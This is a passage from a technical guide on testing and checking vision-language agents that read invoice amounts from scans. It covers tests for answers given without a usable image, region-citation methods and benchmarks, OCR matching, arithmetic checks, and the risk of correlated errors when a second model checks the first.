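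Smaller samples are enough for the special inputs because these inputs are rarer in practice. With 95% confidence, 59 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate of 5% or more. If one invoice in 1,000 arrives without its image and the agent invents an amount in fewer than 5% of those cases, it does so for fewer than one in 20,000 invoices overall.

> Under Rule 6, version 1, an agent must pass this test before it may read invoice amounts for payment, and again after any change to the model, the prompt, the image size or the scanner. The agent receives each input in the table once, through the same software and with the same prompt as in normal work. It passes if no row exceeds its limit.

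| Input | Number | Correct response | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices drawn at random from the past year | 473 | The amount on the paper, to the cent | 1 |
| No image | 59 | No amount | 0 |
| Blank page | 59 | No amount | 0 |
| A different invoice from the same supplier | 59 | A report that the invoice number doesn't match | 0 |
| An invoice with one digit of the total changed | 59 | The total as printed | 0 |
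| An invoice with one digit of the total covered | 59 | The legible digits, with the gap marked | 0 |

The company has to draw the first group from the whole year, because one week's post may come mostly from a few large suppliers with clean layouts. If the agent answers "unreadable" for a legible invoice, the tester counts it separately and draws another invoice until there are 473 answers. The company can use that count to decide whether it has enough clerks to handle the invoices the agent declines.

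For the last row, the tester also has to cover the net amount or the tax. Otherwise the agent could work out the missing digit by addition, which is legitimate but would not show whether the agent admits that it can't read a digit.

Few models on their own would pass the rows that lack a usable image. A model with a mirage rate of 2.9%, the lowest that *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports after training, has only about an 18% chance of getting through 59 inputs without a failure. The rule therefore tests the agent together with the software around it. An ordinary program can refuse to call the model when an image is missing or blank, and it can compare the invoice number the model reads with the one in the request. The rows with altered and covered digits depend much more on the model.

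A model that passes could still make many errors. A company that pays 10,000 invoices a year could have almost 100 wrong amounts at an error rate just under 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would require the model to read 2,995 amounts without an error, and clerks would need about 50 hours to prepare them. For large payments, that time is probably better spent having a second person read each amount, as Rule 4 requires.

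## Pointing to the exact place that a claim comes from

Rule 4 has a clerk read the amount inside a rectangle that the agent recorded, so it works only if the rectangle is in the right place. Rule 6 doesn't test whether it is. A model can read 473 invoice totals correctly and still be unable to show where on the page it found them. If its rectangle lands on the tax line, the clerk types €3,076.67, which differs from the total the agent read, and a correct payment fails the check.

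The agent needs a reliable way to produce a region citation, which links a claim to a rectangle on a specific page of a document.

### Measuring whether a box is in the right place

Researchers usually compare a model's box with a reference box by their intersection over union (IoU). This is the area that both boxes cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

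For example, a reference box from (100, 200) to (300, 260), in pixels from the top left corner of the page, has an area of 200 × 60 = 12,000 pixels. The model's box, from (120, 200) to (320, 260), is the same size but 20 pixels further right. The boxes share 180 × 60 = 10,800 pixels and together cover 12,000 + 12,000 − 10,800 = 13,200, so the IoU is 10,800 / 13,200 ≈ 0.82. A box on the row above, from (100, 130) to (300, 190), shares no pixels with the reference and scores 0, the same as a box in a blank corner of another page.

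Benchmarks commonly accept a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, which can be too lenient for an invoice. The rectangle in Record A contains both the label and the amount. A box over only the left 60% of it scores 0.6 and passes, but might contain "Total due" without the amount. The threshold can also be too strict. If the reference is a whole table with ten equal rows, a box around the one correct row scores 0.1 and fails. A company would do better to test whether the rectangle contains the complete label and amount and no other amount.

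### Four ways to produce a region citation

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model draws the box | Question and page images | Answer, page and coordinates | The box lands on the wrong passage |
| The model cites a block that a parser found | Question, pages and a list of blocks | Answer and block numbers or quotes | The block is too large, or the parser missed it |
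| The model cites a region at each reasoning step | Question and page images | Steps with boxes, then the answer with one box | The box resembles the step's wording but doesn't support it |
| A locator runs after the answer | Page image and finished answer | One or more boxes | It finds the wrong copy of a value, or a place for a false one |

*VISA* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to draw the box itself. Given a question and screenshots of one or three documents, the model writes the answer, the number of the relevant document if there are three, and the coordinates of the box's top left and bottom right corners. It writes the coordinates as ordinary text, so they need not match anything on the page.

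Without special training, Qwen2-VL-72B answered 60.4% of questions about Wikipedia pages correctly, but only 1.5% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5. A trained model about a tenth of its size got 65.2% of the answers and 54.2% of the boxes right. The skill transferred poorly to unfamiliar layouts. After training on Wikipedia pages, the model got 27.8% of the boxes right on biomedical papers. After training on the papers, it got 0.2% right on Wikipedia. An accounts department that receives invoices in hundreds of layouts should therefore test a box-drawing model on its own suppliers' documents.

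Ma and colleagues also examined 50 errors on Wikipedia pages. The model cited the wrong section in 43 of them. In four, it put the box in the wrong place or made it the wrong size, and in the other three it chose a different unit from the reference, such as one cell of a table.

When Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added 2 to 32 irrelevant pages to a model's input in *AttriSwarm*, the model cited irrelevant pages more often and gave fewer correct answers. Their system gives each page to a separate subagent, which decides whether the page is relevant and draws boxes around the evidence without seeing the other pages. A leader agent then combines the results. On questions about slides, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's answer accuracy from 57.1% to 68.4%, and its combined score for citing the right pages and regions from 6.5 to 45.9 out of 100. Part of the gain comes from training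 on similar slides. If a subagent wrongly dismisses a page, however, the leader cannot review it.

### Citing blocks instead of coordinates

A layout parser is a program that divides a page into blocks such as paragraphs, tables and pictures. *NVIDIA Nemotron Parse 1.1* (2025) describes one that returns the text, type and corner coordinates of each block in a fixed reading order. Other software can then number the blocks and prompt the model to put a block number after each sentence it writes, a format that *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) includes among the methods it compares. A program uses that number to look up the block's coordinates, so the model can't draw a box across the lower half of one line and the upper half of the next, though it can still choose the wrong block.

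The model can also quote its evidence and let software locate the quote. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested this on 719 questions about long PDFs from CiteVQA, a benchmark described below. The MinerU parser split the pages into blocks, and a second model matched each quote to the block whose image fitted it best. Six open models answered the questions both ways. On average, they found at most 8.1% of the necessary evidence when they gave coordinates and between 25.9% and 46.9% when they quoted. Quoting also reduced the share of correct answers that lacked an adequate citation from 82–97% to 39–65%, and the quality of the answers hardly changed.

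The gain may be smaller in ordinary use because the reference boxes in CiteVQA also come from MinerU, so a correctly matched quote gets almost exactly the expected borders. However, control experiments in the same paper indicate that the improvement comes mainly from what the models wrote in their quotes.

A block citation can be no more precise than the blocks the parser divides the page into. If the parser treats a 40-line table as one block, the clerk has to search the whole table. Some quality scores also miss a parser's errors. *ParseBench-2* (2026) added 50 boxes over blank areas of a page with 12 elements, and an older measure still scored the result 100%. The paper's own measure deducts points for extra and loose boxes. Recall, the share of the necessary evidence that a model cites, has the same weakness as the older measure, because adding boxes can never lower it. A company that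 uses recall should also limit how many boxes an agent may attach to one claim.

### A region for each reasoning step

A single box given with the final answer doesn't show how the model reached it. *Look as You Think* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has the model attach a page number and a box to each reasoning step that refers to the document, then choose one of the boxes as evidence for the answer. On an invoice, the first step might cite the summary table and the second might cite the "Total due" line.

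They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and people had corrected. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the better ones more likely. The program gives separate rewards for a correct answer, a final box in the right place and the right format. The reward for the steps is

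R_step = ½ × (1[S ≥ τ] + 1[I ≤ δ]) × 1[R_acc ≥ ε].

Each square bracket counts as 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. S measures how similar a step's wording is to the part of the page inside its box, and the formula uses the worst-matching step. The threshold τ is 0.3. I is the highest IoU between any two boxes, so a response that keeps citing the same region loses half of the reward. R_acc is the score for the answer, and the last bracket makes the whole reward 0 if that score is too low.

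The researchers then removed parts of the reward. Without the limit on overlap, the model reused large boxes from step to step. Without any reward or condition tied to the correct answer, the average step score on multi-page Wikipedia questions rose from 71.8 to 81.7, while correct answers fell from 64.5% to 31.7%. So a model can cite well-matched regions and still reach a false conclusion. The limit on overlap may cause problems for invoices, though, because a valid calculation can need the same table twice.

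After training with all the rewards, the model placed 53.7% of its final boxes correctly on single Wikipedia pages, up from 2.2% before training. The paper reports 28.3% for VISA on this test, but VISA's paper reports 54.2%, so it is unclear which method is better on it. The scores for the steps should also be read with caution, because they come from the same function that the model was trained to satisfy.

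### Finding the place after the answer

A company can also let one model answer and use other software to find the answer on the page. Chen and colleagues built such a locator, DocExplainerV0, and compared it with a plain search for the answer in the page's OCR text. When Claude Sonnet 4 drew its own boxes, their average IoU was 0.03. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 0.19 with the locator and 0.49 with the plain search. Every answer in this test appears word for word on the page, which favours the search. The search would fail on an answer that the model calculated or rephrased. If it can't find the complete answer, it looks for the first word, so it could match "Total due" to any "Total" in the document.

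A false answer is more dangerous than a missing one. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) contains a prompt for locating text that requires a box for every requested item and has no option for "not found". If an agent misreads an invoice total of €18,460.00 as €18,640.00 and asks such a locator to find the wrong figure, the locator might return a box around the correct one because it is the closest match on the page. The error would then have a citation. An exact text search would find nothing, which would alert the company to the problem.

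For printed amounts, quoting and exact search make a good combination:

> Rule 7, version 1, applies to every payment amount that an agent reads from a scan. The agent quotes the label and the amount as printed. A program searches the OCR text of every page for this exact wording and records a rectangle around each match. If there is no match, a clerk looks at the scan and either marks the place or rejects the amount. The OCR software must be independent of the agent's model.

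The last sentence prevents a repeat of Record B, in which the agent used its own misreading to confirm its claim. The OCR software will sometimes misread an amount that the agent read correctly, and the clerk will then check a page unnecessarily. This small amount of extra work is worthwhile because the comparison also catches amounts that the agent misread and the software read correctly.

### How well models cite long documents

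The most detailed test of region citations so far is *CiteVQA*, which Ma, Li and colleagues published in May 2026. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging 40.6 pages each. About half of the questions involve one document, and the rest involve several. A model must answer each question and attach boxes around whole elements, such as a complete paragraph or table.

To build the benchmark, the software MinerU divided the pages into elements, and AI agents collected related elements into packages of evidence. Language models then wrote questions and answers from these packages. Another model checked that the evidence was sufficient by answering each question from the package alone. The researchers also discarded questions that a model could answer without any document, which removed many of the cues that let models guess in tests for mirages.

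CiteVQA then identified the crucial evidence by hiding one element at a time and asking a strong model the question again. An element counted as crucial if the model no longer answered correctly without it. If the model still answered correctly no matter which element was hidden, CiteVQA dropped the question. This probably excludes many facts that a document states twice, because hiding one copy leaves the other visible. Invoices often repeat the total on a payment slip, for example, so CiteVQA offers little guidance on which copy an agent should cite.

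Three scores determine the result for each question. A judge model rates the answer (Ans) and the relevance of the cited regions (Rel) from 0 to 5. Recall (Rec) is the share of crucial elements that the model's boxes match with an IoU of at least 0.5. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) combines them:

SAA = 1 if Ans ≥ 4 and (Rel ≥ 4 or Rec ≥ 0.6), otherwise 0.

A model that answers well and finds two of three crucial elements passes, since its recall is 0.67. If it finds one of two, it passes only when the judge rates the regions 4 or higher. The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of the 20 models.

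| Model | Answer | Right pages found | Recall | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 61.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

GPT-5.4 gave the best answers but ranked third on SAA, which also takes citations into account. Its two scores differ by 28.1 points, but the answer score averages ratings while SAA counts passes, so the difference is not the share of its correct answers that had bad citations. The ranking is still informative. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well as the leaders but passed on fewer than one in five questions.

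Ma and colleagues use the term "attribution hallucination" for a correct answer that cites the wrong place. In one example, a user asked for the hourly rates in the optional years of a contract. GPT-5.4 correctly gave $170 for a technical lead in the first year but cited a different price table, which shows $145. A reader who followed the citation would conclude that the $170 rate was a mistake.

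Imprecise boxes caused only 1% to 5% of the failures. Citations to a wrong page or element caused 34.8% to 51.7%, and wrong answers caused the rest. A citation may be counted as pointing to a wrong element even when the model chose the right paragraph, because the coordinates it wrote can fall on another one. The experiment with quotes suggests that this happens often in open models, because the same models found far more of the evidence once they no longer had to write coordinates. That experiment did not include GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

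Image size had a large effect on citations. Halving the number of pixels per page lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's answer score from 72.3 to 66.8, but its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8. A service that shrinks a scan can therefore damage the citations well before it noticeably damages the answers. Differences in image size also make the comparison between models somewhat unfair, since most open models received pages of at most 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while GPT-5.4 received larger ones and Gemini read the PDFs directly. Gemini may have had a second advantage, because a Gemini model helped select the benchmark's evidence.

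### How much depends on the judge

CiteVQA used Qwen3-VL-235B as its judge, which was also one of the models it tested. A model can pass a question on the judge's relevance rating without reaching the recall threshold of 0.6, and the published averages show that this happened. GPT-5.4's recall averaged 0.31, so it can have reached 0.6 on at most about 52% of the questions (0.31 / 0.6), even if its recall was zero on all the others. It passed 59%, so at least seven percentage points of its score depend on the judge alone. The true number is probably much higher.

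Including a judge is useful because a fact may also appear in a part of the document that the masking procedure didn't select, and a citation to that part deserves credit. But the judge is instructed to give most good citations a 3 or a 4, and the pass mark is 4, so the result often depends on which of those two ratings the judge chooses.

Ma and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 200 samples. For GPT-5.4, the judge's average relevance rating was 3.08 and the experts' was 2.92. The differences between the raters were not statistically significant. But the judge and the experts could have similar averages and still disagree about individual citations, and SAA depends on individual ratings. Reporting how often both placed the same citation on the same side of the pass mark would have been more useful.

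### DocAttriBench and newer scores

De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, avoid a judge for the citations. Their benchmark is much larger, with 295,554 questions about 237,418 page images, but simpler, because each question concerns a single page. Their masking procedure also differs. It measures how much less likely the known answer becomes when a block is hidden:

Δ = log ρ(masked page) − log ρ(original page)

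Here ρ is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. It equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to each piece of the answer. If this mean is 0.8 with the block visible and 0.2 with it hidden, Δ is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The block with the highest Δ becomes the reference. The software discards the question if that Δ is below 0.1, and in most cases also if the second-highest Δ is too close to it. People checked samples of the remaining references from the source collections, and for some collections they agreed with more than 95%.

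A model fully passes a question only if both its answer and its box are right. The best general model, Qwen3-VL-32B, did so on 25.4% of the questions, averaged over seven collections, and the other general models all scored below 10%. Training on the benchmark raised the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B from 9.4% to 37.0%, so training in citation seems to matter more than size. The comparison included only open models.

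Scores for the newest commercial models are scarce. *AttriSwarm*, published in November, tested the older GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on part of CiteVQA. GPT-6 Astra may well cite better than GPT-5.4, but a company that relies on it has to measure this itself. Liu, Zhang and Xiao trained an open 8-billion-parameter model to choose better quotes, which raised its SAA on their 719 questions from 22.4 to 33.8.

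### Did the cited place produce the answer?

Even an accurate citation may not show how the agent got its answer. The agent could have copied €18,460.00 from the purchase order and then looked for the same figure on the invoice. In the contract example from CiteVQA, GPT-5.4 gave a rate of $170 but cited a table that shows $145, so the answer can't have come from that table. A locator that runs after the agent has answered can't show where the answer came from. Citing during the reasoning is only slightly better evidence, since a model can write down a region and then ignore it.

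Masking gives more direct evidence. De Grandis and colleagues tested 1,600 questions by hiding the reference region and measuring how much the probability of the known answer changed. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average probability of each piece of the answer fell to about 40% of its original value, compared with about 79% when a random region of the same size was hidden. Hiding the reference region made the answer less likely in 98.8% of cases, but this result is partly circular because Qwen had helped choose the regions. For InternVL2.5-8B, which did not help choose them, the share was 88.9%.

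This shows that the reference regions matter to the models, but not that the regions a model cites by itself do. A company can test whether its own agent depends on the regions it cites by covering the cited rectangle and asking for the total again. If the agent still reports €18,460.00, it can get the amount from somewhere else, such as a second copy, the purchase order or the sum of the net amount and tax. If it answers "unreadable", but still reads the total when the tester covers a different area of the same size, it probably did depend on the cited rectangle. The test needs two extra requests per claim, so it is more practical for samples than for every invoice.

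An outside checker often doesn't need to know how the agent arrived at a claim. If a clerk wants to know whether an invoice total is €18,460.00, a rectangle around "Total due €18,460.00" on the invoice is enough to confirm it. Similarly, book authors look up footnotes after writing a sentence, and readers can still use the footnotes to check it.

How the agent arrived at an amount matters more when someone wants to predict its future errors, for example on invoices that differ from their purchase orders. Searching for support after the agent has answered can also produce one-sided evidence. A locator that searches for €18,460.00 will find it on page 3, but it isn't searching for a credit note on page 5. The record should therefore state whether the agent gave the citation with its answer or other software found it later. In both cases, the "does not establish" field should include "that the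 agent took the amount from this place".

### Citing an absence or a calculation

A claim that something is absent, such as "The invoice charges no late fee", has no single place to cite. The models in *VISA* and *Look as You Think* learned to reply "No answer" when none of the pages contained an answer, but that reply doesn't show where the model looked. *Look as You Think* also reports an average precision of 65% for such cases, which would normally mean that about one in three of these replies was wrong.

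A citation for a claim that something is absent should cover the whole area searched. If the claim is that the invoice has no late fee, that means a rectangle around the full printed area of every page. The citation should also say what would have counted as a late fee, for example any charge labelled "late", "overdue", "interest" or "reminder". The closest match should have its own rectangle. If page 5 contains the sentence "We charge 8% interest after 30 days", a rectangle around it lets a reviewer quickly see that it is a condition and not a charge on this invoice.

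A system like AttriSwarm already records whether each page it examines is relevant, which is a useful basis for such a list. But it examines only the pages an earlier search selected. For an absence claim, the company would have to turn off this selection and send every page to a subagent.

For a calculation, the instructions in *CiteVQA* require a box for each piece of evidence but none for a step that is only arithmetic, because the result of a calculation may not appear anywhere in the document. For the invoice, the citation could look like this:

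| Step | Value | Place in the 2,480 × 3,508 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Net amount | €15,383.33 | Page 3, (1,180, 2,745) to (2,210, 2,808) |
| Tax | €3,076.67 | Page 3, (1,180, 2,825) to (2,210, 2,888) |
| Net amount + tax, added by a program | €18,460.00 | None |
| Printed total | €18,460.00 | Page 3, (1,180, 2,905) to (2,210, 2,968) |

The third row should give the formula instead of a rectangle, so that a reviewer can repeat the calculation. An ordinary program should do the arithmetic, and the record should include the program's rounding rule. If the calculation uses a number from outside the invoice, such as an exchange rate, the record should also include that number's source and date.

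## Checking that the cited place supports the claim

A citation shows a reviewer where to look, but a person or a program still has to check that the cited place supports the claim. A clerk can compare an invoice total with the cited rectangle in half a minute, or about 83 hours a year for 10,000 invoices. But the agent also reports names, dates, account numbers and contract terms, and checking all of them by hand would use up much of the time the agent saves. Software can run some checks before the company acts on a claim. The table applies six of them to the misread invoice, which shows €18,460.00 where the agent reported €18,640.00.

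| Check | Extra cost per claim | Would it catch the misread total? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the cited crop | One short model call | Yes, if the second reading is right | The same model can repeat its mistake |
| Match the text exactly | Almost none after OCR | Yes, if the OCR software read the digits correctly | The right number in the wrong role |
| Recompute the sums | Almost none | Yes, if the net amount and tax are right | Errors that still add up |
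| Ask a model to judge support | One model call | Uncertain | The judge can share the error |
| Withhold the image | One model call | No | All misreadings |
| Use a second, different reader | One OCR run or model call | Yes, unless both misread it alike | Faults in the scan itself |

### Rereading only the cited crop

The program cuts the cited rectangle out of the full-size scan and asks a model what the crop shows. The invoice rectangle measures 1,030 by 63 pixels, which takes 37 × 3 = 111 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, compared with 1,551 for the reduced page. The crop needs about 7% as much image input and keeps the scan's full 300 dpi.

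Crops help if they show the right place. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of 1,623 questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 answered 81.4% correctly from the relevant pages and 85.2% from regions that people had marked. In another test, which used the same answering model throughout, that model got 77.0% right from human-marked regions but at most 52.8% from regions that models had drawn. A failed reread may therefore mean that the box is wrong and the claim is right, so the program should record "amount not visible here" separately from "different amount".

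A second look can also make a correct answer wrong. In *Learning to Look Again*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that decides from a low-resolution view whether a model should also see a crop. With one model, the crops corrected 107 wrong answers but made 27 right ones wrong, about one in five of the changes. The average image input rose from 256 to 391 tokens, the units a model processes. Their software can widen a crop to include the unit next to a number or the label next to a value.

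The wording of the question matters too. In *DoubleTake*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model read a document twice and propose two answers. A planner compared the answers and wrote one factual question that would decide between them. A verifier then answered that question from the pages without seeing either proposal. Over 4,816 questions, the final answers were right 66.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the verifier received the original question again and 64.6% without a verifier. The gain is small for a procedure that takes eight model calls per question. When both proposals were wrong, only 13.2% of the final answers were right.

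For the invoice, the question should be "What amount is printed beside 'Total due'?", because "Is the total €18,640.00?" gives the checker the answer it is supposed to test.

### Matching numbers and names

Rule 7 already has a program search the OCR text for the quoted label and amount, and the number of matches is itself informative. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC, 2026) treats a value with no match on the page as a strong sign of error and a value with several matches as ambiguous. Its program first converts amounts to a common form. It takes the last comma or point as the decimal separator if one or two digits follow it, so "18.460,00" and "18,460.00" count as the same number.

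*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) also searches near labels such as "Amount Due:" to catch real numbers taken from the wrong line. If it finds no exact match, it accepts a similar string with a lower score. Accepting similar strings is reasonable for names, where "Mueller" and "Müller" may be the same supplier, but dangerous for amounts. A common similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the strings' combined length. The strings "18,460.00" and "18,640.00" have eight matching characters in order, so they score 2 × 8 / 18, or about 89%. A program that accepts anything above 85% would approve the misread total.

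Requiring exact matches means rejecting some documents. In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) kept only receipts for which every extracted value appeared word for word in the OCR text. With the model Pixtral-12B, 83% of one set of receipts passed and 56% of a harder set. The F1 score was only slightly higher for the receipts that passed than for the full sets, at 70.3 versus 69.0 on the first set and 42.9 versus 40.5 on the harder one.

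### Recomputing the arithmetic

Ordinary code can add the net amount and the tax and compare the result with the total. Hemmer and colleagues applied such rules after the text match, and 44% of the receipts in the first set and 20% in the second passed both checks. The receipts that passed had F1 scores of only 74.0 and 45.4. This is partly because the program skips a rule if one of its values is missing, so a model that extracts few fields breaks few rules. A skipped rule should therefore count as undecided, not as passed. With a better model, which they had trained on the first set, 85% of receipts passed, but about one in six of those still contained a wrong field.

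Hemmer and colleagues allow the two sides of a sum to differ by 0.5%, which is €92.30 on a total of €18,460.00. The €180 error would fail this test, but if the agent had swapped the 6 and the 0 and reported €18,406.00, the €54 difference would pass. For most invoices, a tolerance of a few cents should be enough to allow for rounding.

Correct readings can also break a rule. After a person corrected the labels of both sets, 3.5% and 4.5% of the receipts still did. The most common cause was confusion between commas and decimal points, and a few sellers had added incorrectly. At similar rates, 10,000 invoices would produce 350 to 450 alarms even if the agent read every one perfectly.

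When a sum fails, a person should therefore check the page, rather than let the agent retry until the numbers fit. Hemmer and colleagues tested something close to such retrying by generating 16 readings of each receipt and keeping one that passed. The share of receipts with a passing reading rose from 44% to 83% in the first set, while their F1 score fell from 74.0 to 71.5. If an agent may retry, the record should include every attempt.

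Language models are a poor substitute for code when checking sums. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) gave models the text of 43 clean sets of company accounts and 62 with a planted error, along with a checklist of sums to verify. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts as wrong. One model raised no false alarms and caught every planted error, but it caught only 79% after Panda rounded the figures to make them more realistic.

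### Asking a model whether the passage supports the claim

A claim such as "This clause allows termination" has no amount to match or add up, but an entailment model can check whether the cited passage implies the claim. A company can also prompt a general model to do this.

Both the claims and the judgements are less reliable when the evidence is an image. In *MAVIS*, Song, Park and Kim (2026) gave four models questions about photographs, along with five retrieved documents to cite in their answers. GPT-4.1 scored how well the cited documents supported each sentence. The models scored 66.7 to 79.1 out of 100 for text documents, but 17.0 to 53.1 for image documents.

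When the models received text and image documents together, the average support score for image citations fell from 46.9 to 26.8, while the score for text citations fell only from 75.2 to 71.9. Song and colleagues then had the models write down what each document contained before seeing the question, which raised the image score from 26.8 to 56.0.

The models in this test date from 2024, and the documents came from general web searches, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current agent reads invoices. The test's reading sequence is still worth copying, so an agent that receives a purchase order as text and an invoice as a scan should transcribe the invoice before it sees the purchase order.

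Song and colleagues also tested small entailment models against their own labels. The best one for text had an F1 score of 53.7 and the best one for images had 50.1, which are low scores for a tool meant to catch other models' mistakes. GPT-4.1 did better, with support scores that correlated with people's at 0.90 for whole sentences and 0.80 for individual citations.

A second model is more useful for checking a plain transcription when it transcribes the page itself than when it judges the existing text. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 1,000 PDF pages whose transcriptions people had graded. In judging, a model saw the page and the transcription and rated the quality. In rereading, the same model transcribed the page, and a program measured how far the two texts differed. Across three models, judging gave F1 scores of 36.1 to 40.0 and rereading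 gave 48.0 to 51.3. However, GPT-4o recognised the best transcriptions more accurately by judging.

Judges also tend to approve mistakes they would have made themselves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

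### Withholding the image

The program can test whether an answer depends on the scan by sending the same question again without the scan. This is a coarse version of the masking that Ma and colleagues used to find the crucial evidence for CiteVQA. If the agent still reports €18,640.00, the amount came from somewhere else, perhaps the purchase order. If the answer changes, the agent used the scan but may have misread it.

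An unchanged answer can also be right. For 46.1% of the test questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, at least one of five models answered correctly without any image. The check can therefore reveal a missing or ignored image, but it can't detect a misreading.

Miah and colleagues proposed a cheaper test in June 2026. Their detector, TC-LIA, checks whether the image and the question belong together, using CLIP, an older model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP processes an image in small patches and through many layers. At each layer, TC-LIA finds the ten patches most similar to the question and averages their similarity. This average tends to rise in the later layers if the image is relevant and to stay flatter if it isn't. The detector combines four values:

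score = 0.50 F + 0.25 L + 0.15 (L − E) + 0.10 S

F is the similarity of the whole image to the question, E and L are the average patch similarities in the early and late layers, and S is the slope across all layers. The program withholds the answer if the score is too low. The image analysis takes about 0.17 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the model to answer.

TC-LIA cut the mirage rate from 57.3–75.0%, depending on the model, to 7.5%. These rates are shares of all test inputs, and only a quarter of the inputs had the right image, so a system that always answers has a mirage rate of 75%. TC-LIA still let through 10% of the inputs without the right image.

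TC-LIA also rejected valid inputs. It classified 83.5% of all inputs correctly and wrongly let through 7.5%. Most of the remaining 9% were probably valid inputs that it withheld. Since valid inputs made up 25% of the test, it may have rejected as many as 36% of them. The layer-by-layer tracking adds little, since a version that used only F had a mirage rate of 7.7% and an accuracy of 82.1%.

The detector is weakest at rejecting wrong images from the right field. With a simple filter for blank pages added, its score ranked a relevant image above one from a different field 90.5% of the time, but above a wrong image from the same field only 74.0% of the time. An invoice from the right supplier with the wrong number would probably pass. Because TC-LIA tests only relevance, it would also accept the correct scan even if the agent had misread the total.

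### Teaching a model to decline

A company can also train the model to decline to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, from October 2026, describes a two-stage method. The first stage trains the part that connects images to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than other images. The second trains the model to answer a question when it comes with the right image and to decline the same question when the image is blank or wrong.

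Training on wrong images was essential. Training with only valid and blank images removed mirages on blank pages, but the mirage rate on wrong images from the same field was still 91.6%. Training with general examples of unanswerable questions, but no wrong images, left an overall mirage rate of 77.3%.

Training also makes the model decline questions it could answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so on 2.6% of valid images before training and on an average of 14.8% after it, with a range of 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs. After one training run, InternVL3-8B declined on 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust the balance between false refusals and mirages after training. In one case, changing the threshold for declining lowered false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

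Suppose ten of 10,000 invoices arrive with the image of another invoice. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would reduce the mirages among those ten from about four to two or three, but it would also add about 1,220 refusals of good scans. The test covered ten fields, several of them medical, so the rates for invoices could be quite different. A program that compares the invoice number with the request would catch the same wrong images without refusing so many good ones.

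### Two readers and 10,000 invoices

A second reader is the most general check on a misreading, and its value depends on whether the two readers make the same mistakes. Suppose each misreads 2% of 10,000 totals, or 200 invoices. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4

invoices. Even these four pass unnoticed only if both readers report the same wrong amount. But if the second reader repeats half of the first reader's 200 errors exactly, 100 wrong amounts pass.

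| Second reader | Its error rate | First reader's errors that it repeats exactly | Wrong amounts that pass | Disagreements to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 2% at most | 4 at most | About 395 |
| Similar | 2% | 50% | 100 | About 200 |
| Less accurate but very different | 5% | 1% | 2 | About 690 |

The least accurate reader gives the best protection. At half a minute each, its 690 disagreements would take a clerk just under six hours a year. The similar reader looks best to the accounts department because it causes the fewest disagreements.

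The 2% is an assumption and may be optimistic. In *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), a commercial tool extracted 94% of all invoice fields correctly. If totals had the same 6% error rate, a second reader that repeated half the errors would let 300 wrong amounts through.

Several studies have measured how often models share errors, though mostly on text questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the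 best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so disagreement between models is more useful for flagging answers to check than for choosing an answer by vote.

There are many more ways to misread an amount than to choose a wrong quiz option, so the same error may repeat less often on invoices. *Consensus Entropy* supports this view, since models that transcribed text correctly agreed closely and those that made errors usually diverged. But when Jin and colleagues asked the same model five times for each field on invoices and order forms, many errors were systematic, with the model returning the same wrong value every time. Asking one model twice is therefore the weakest form of this check.

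Traditional OCR works well alongside a vision-language model because it makes different errors. Lee and colleagues describe it as having essentially no language prior, or learned expectation of what the text will say. When Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts in *Reading or Guessing?*, all five vision-language models departed further from the displayed text than either of two traditional OCR systems. Gardella and colleagues found that traditional systems mainly fail to recognise characters, whereas vision-language models can make other kinds of errors, such as inventing names.

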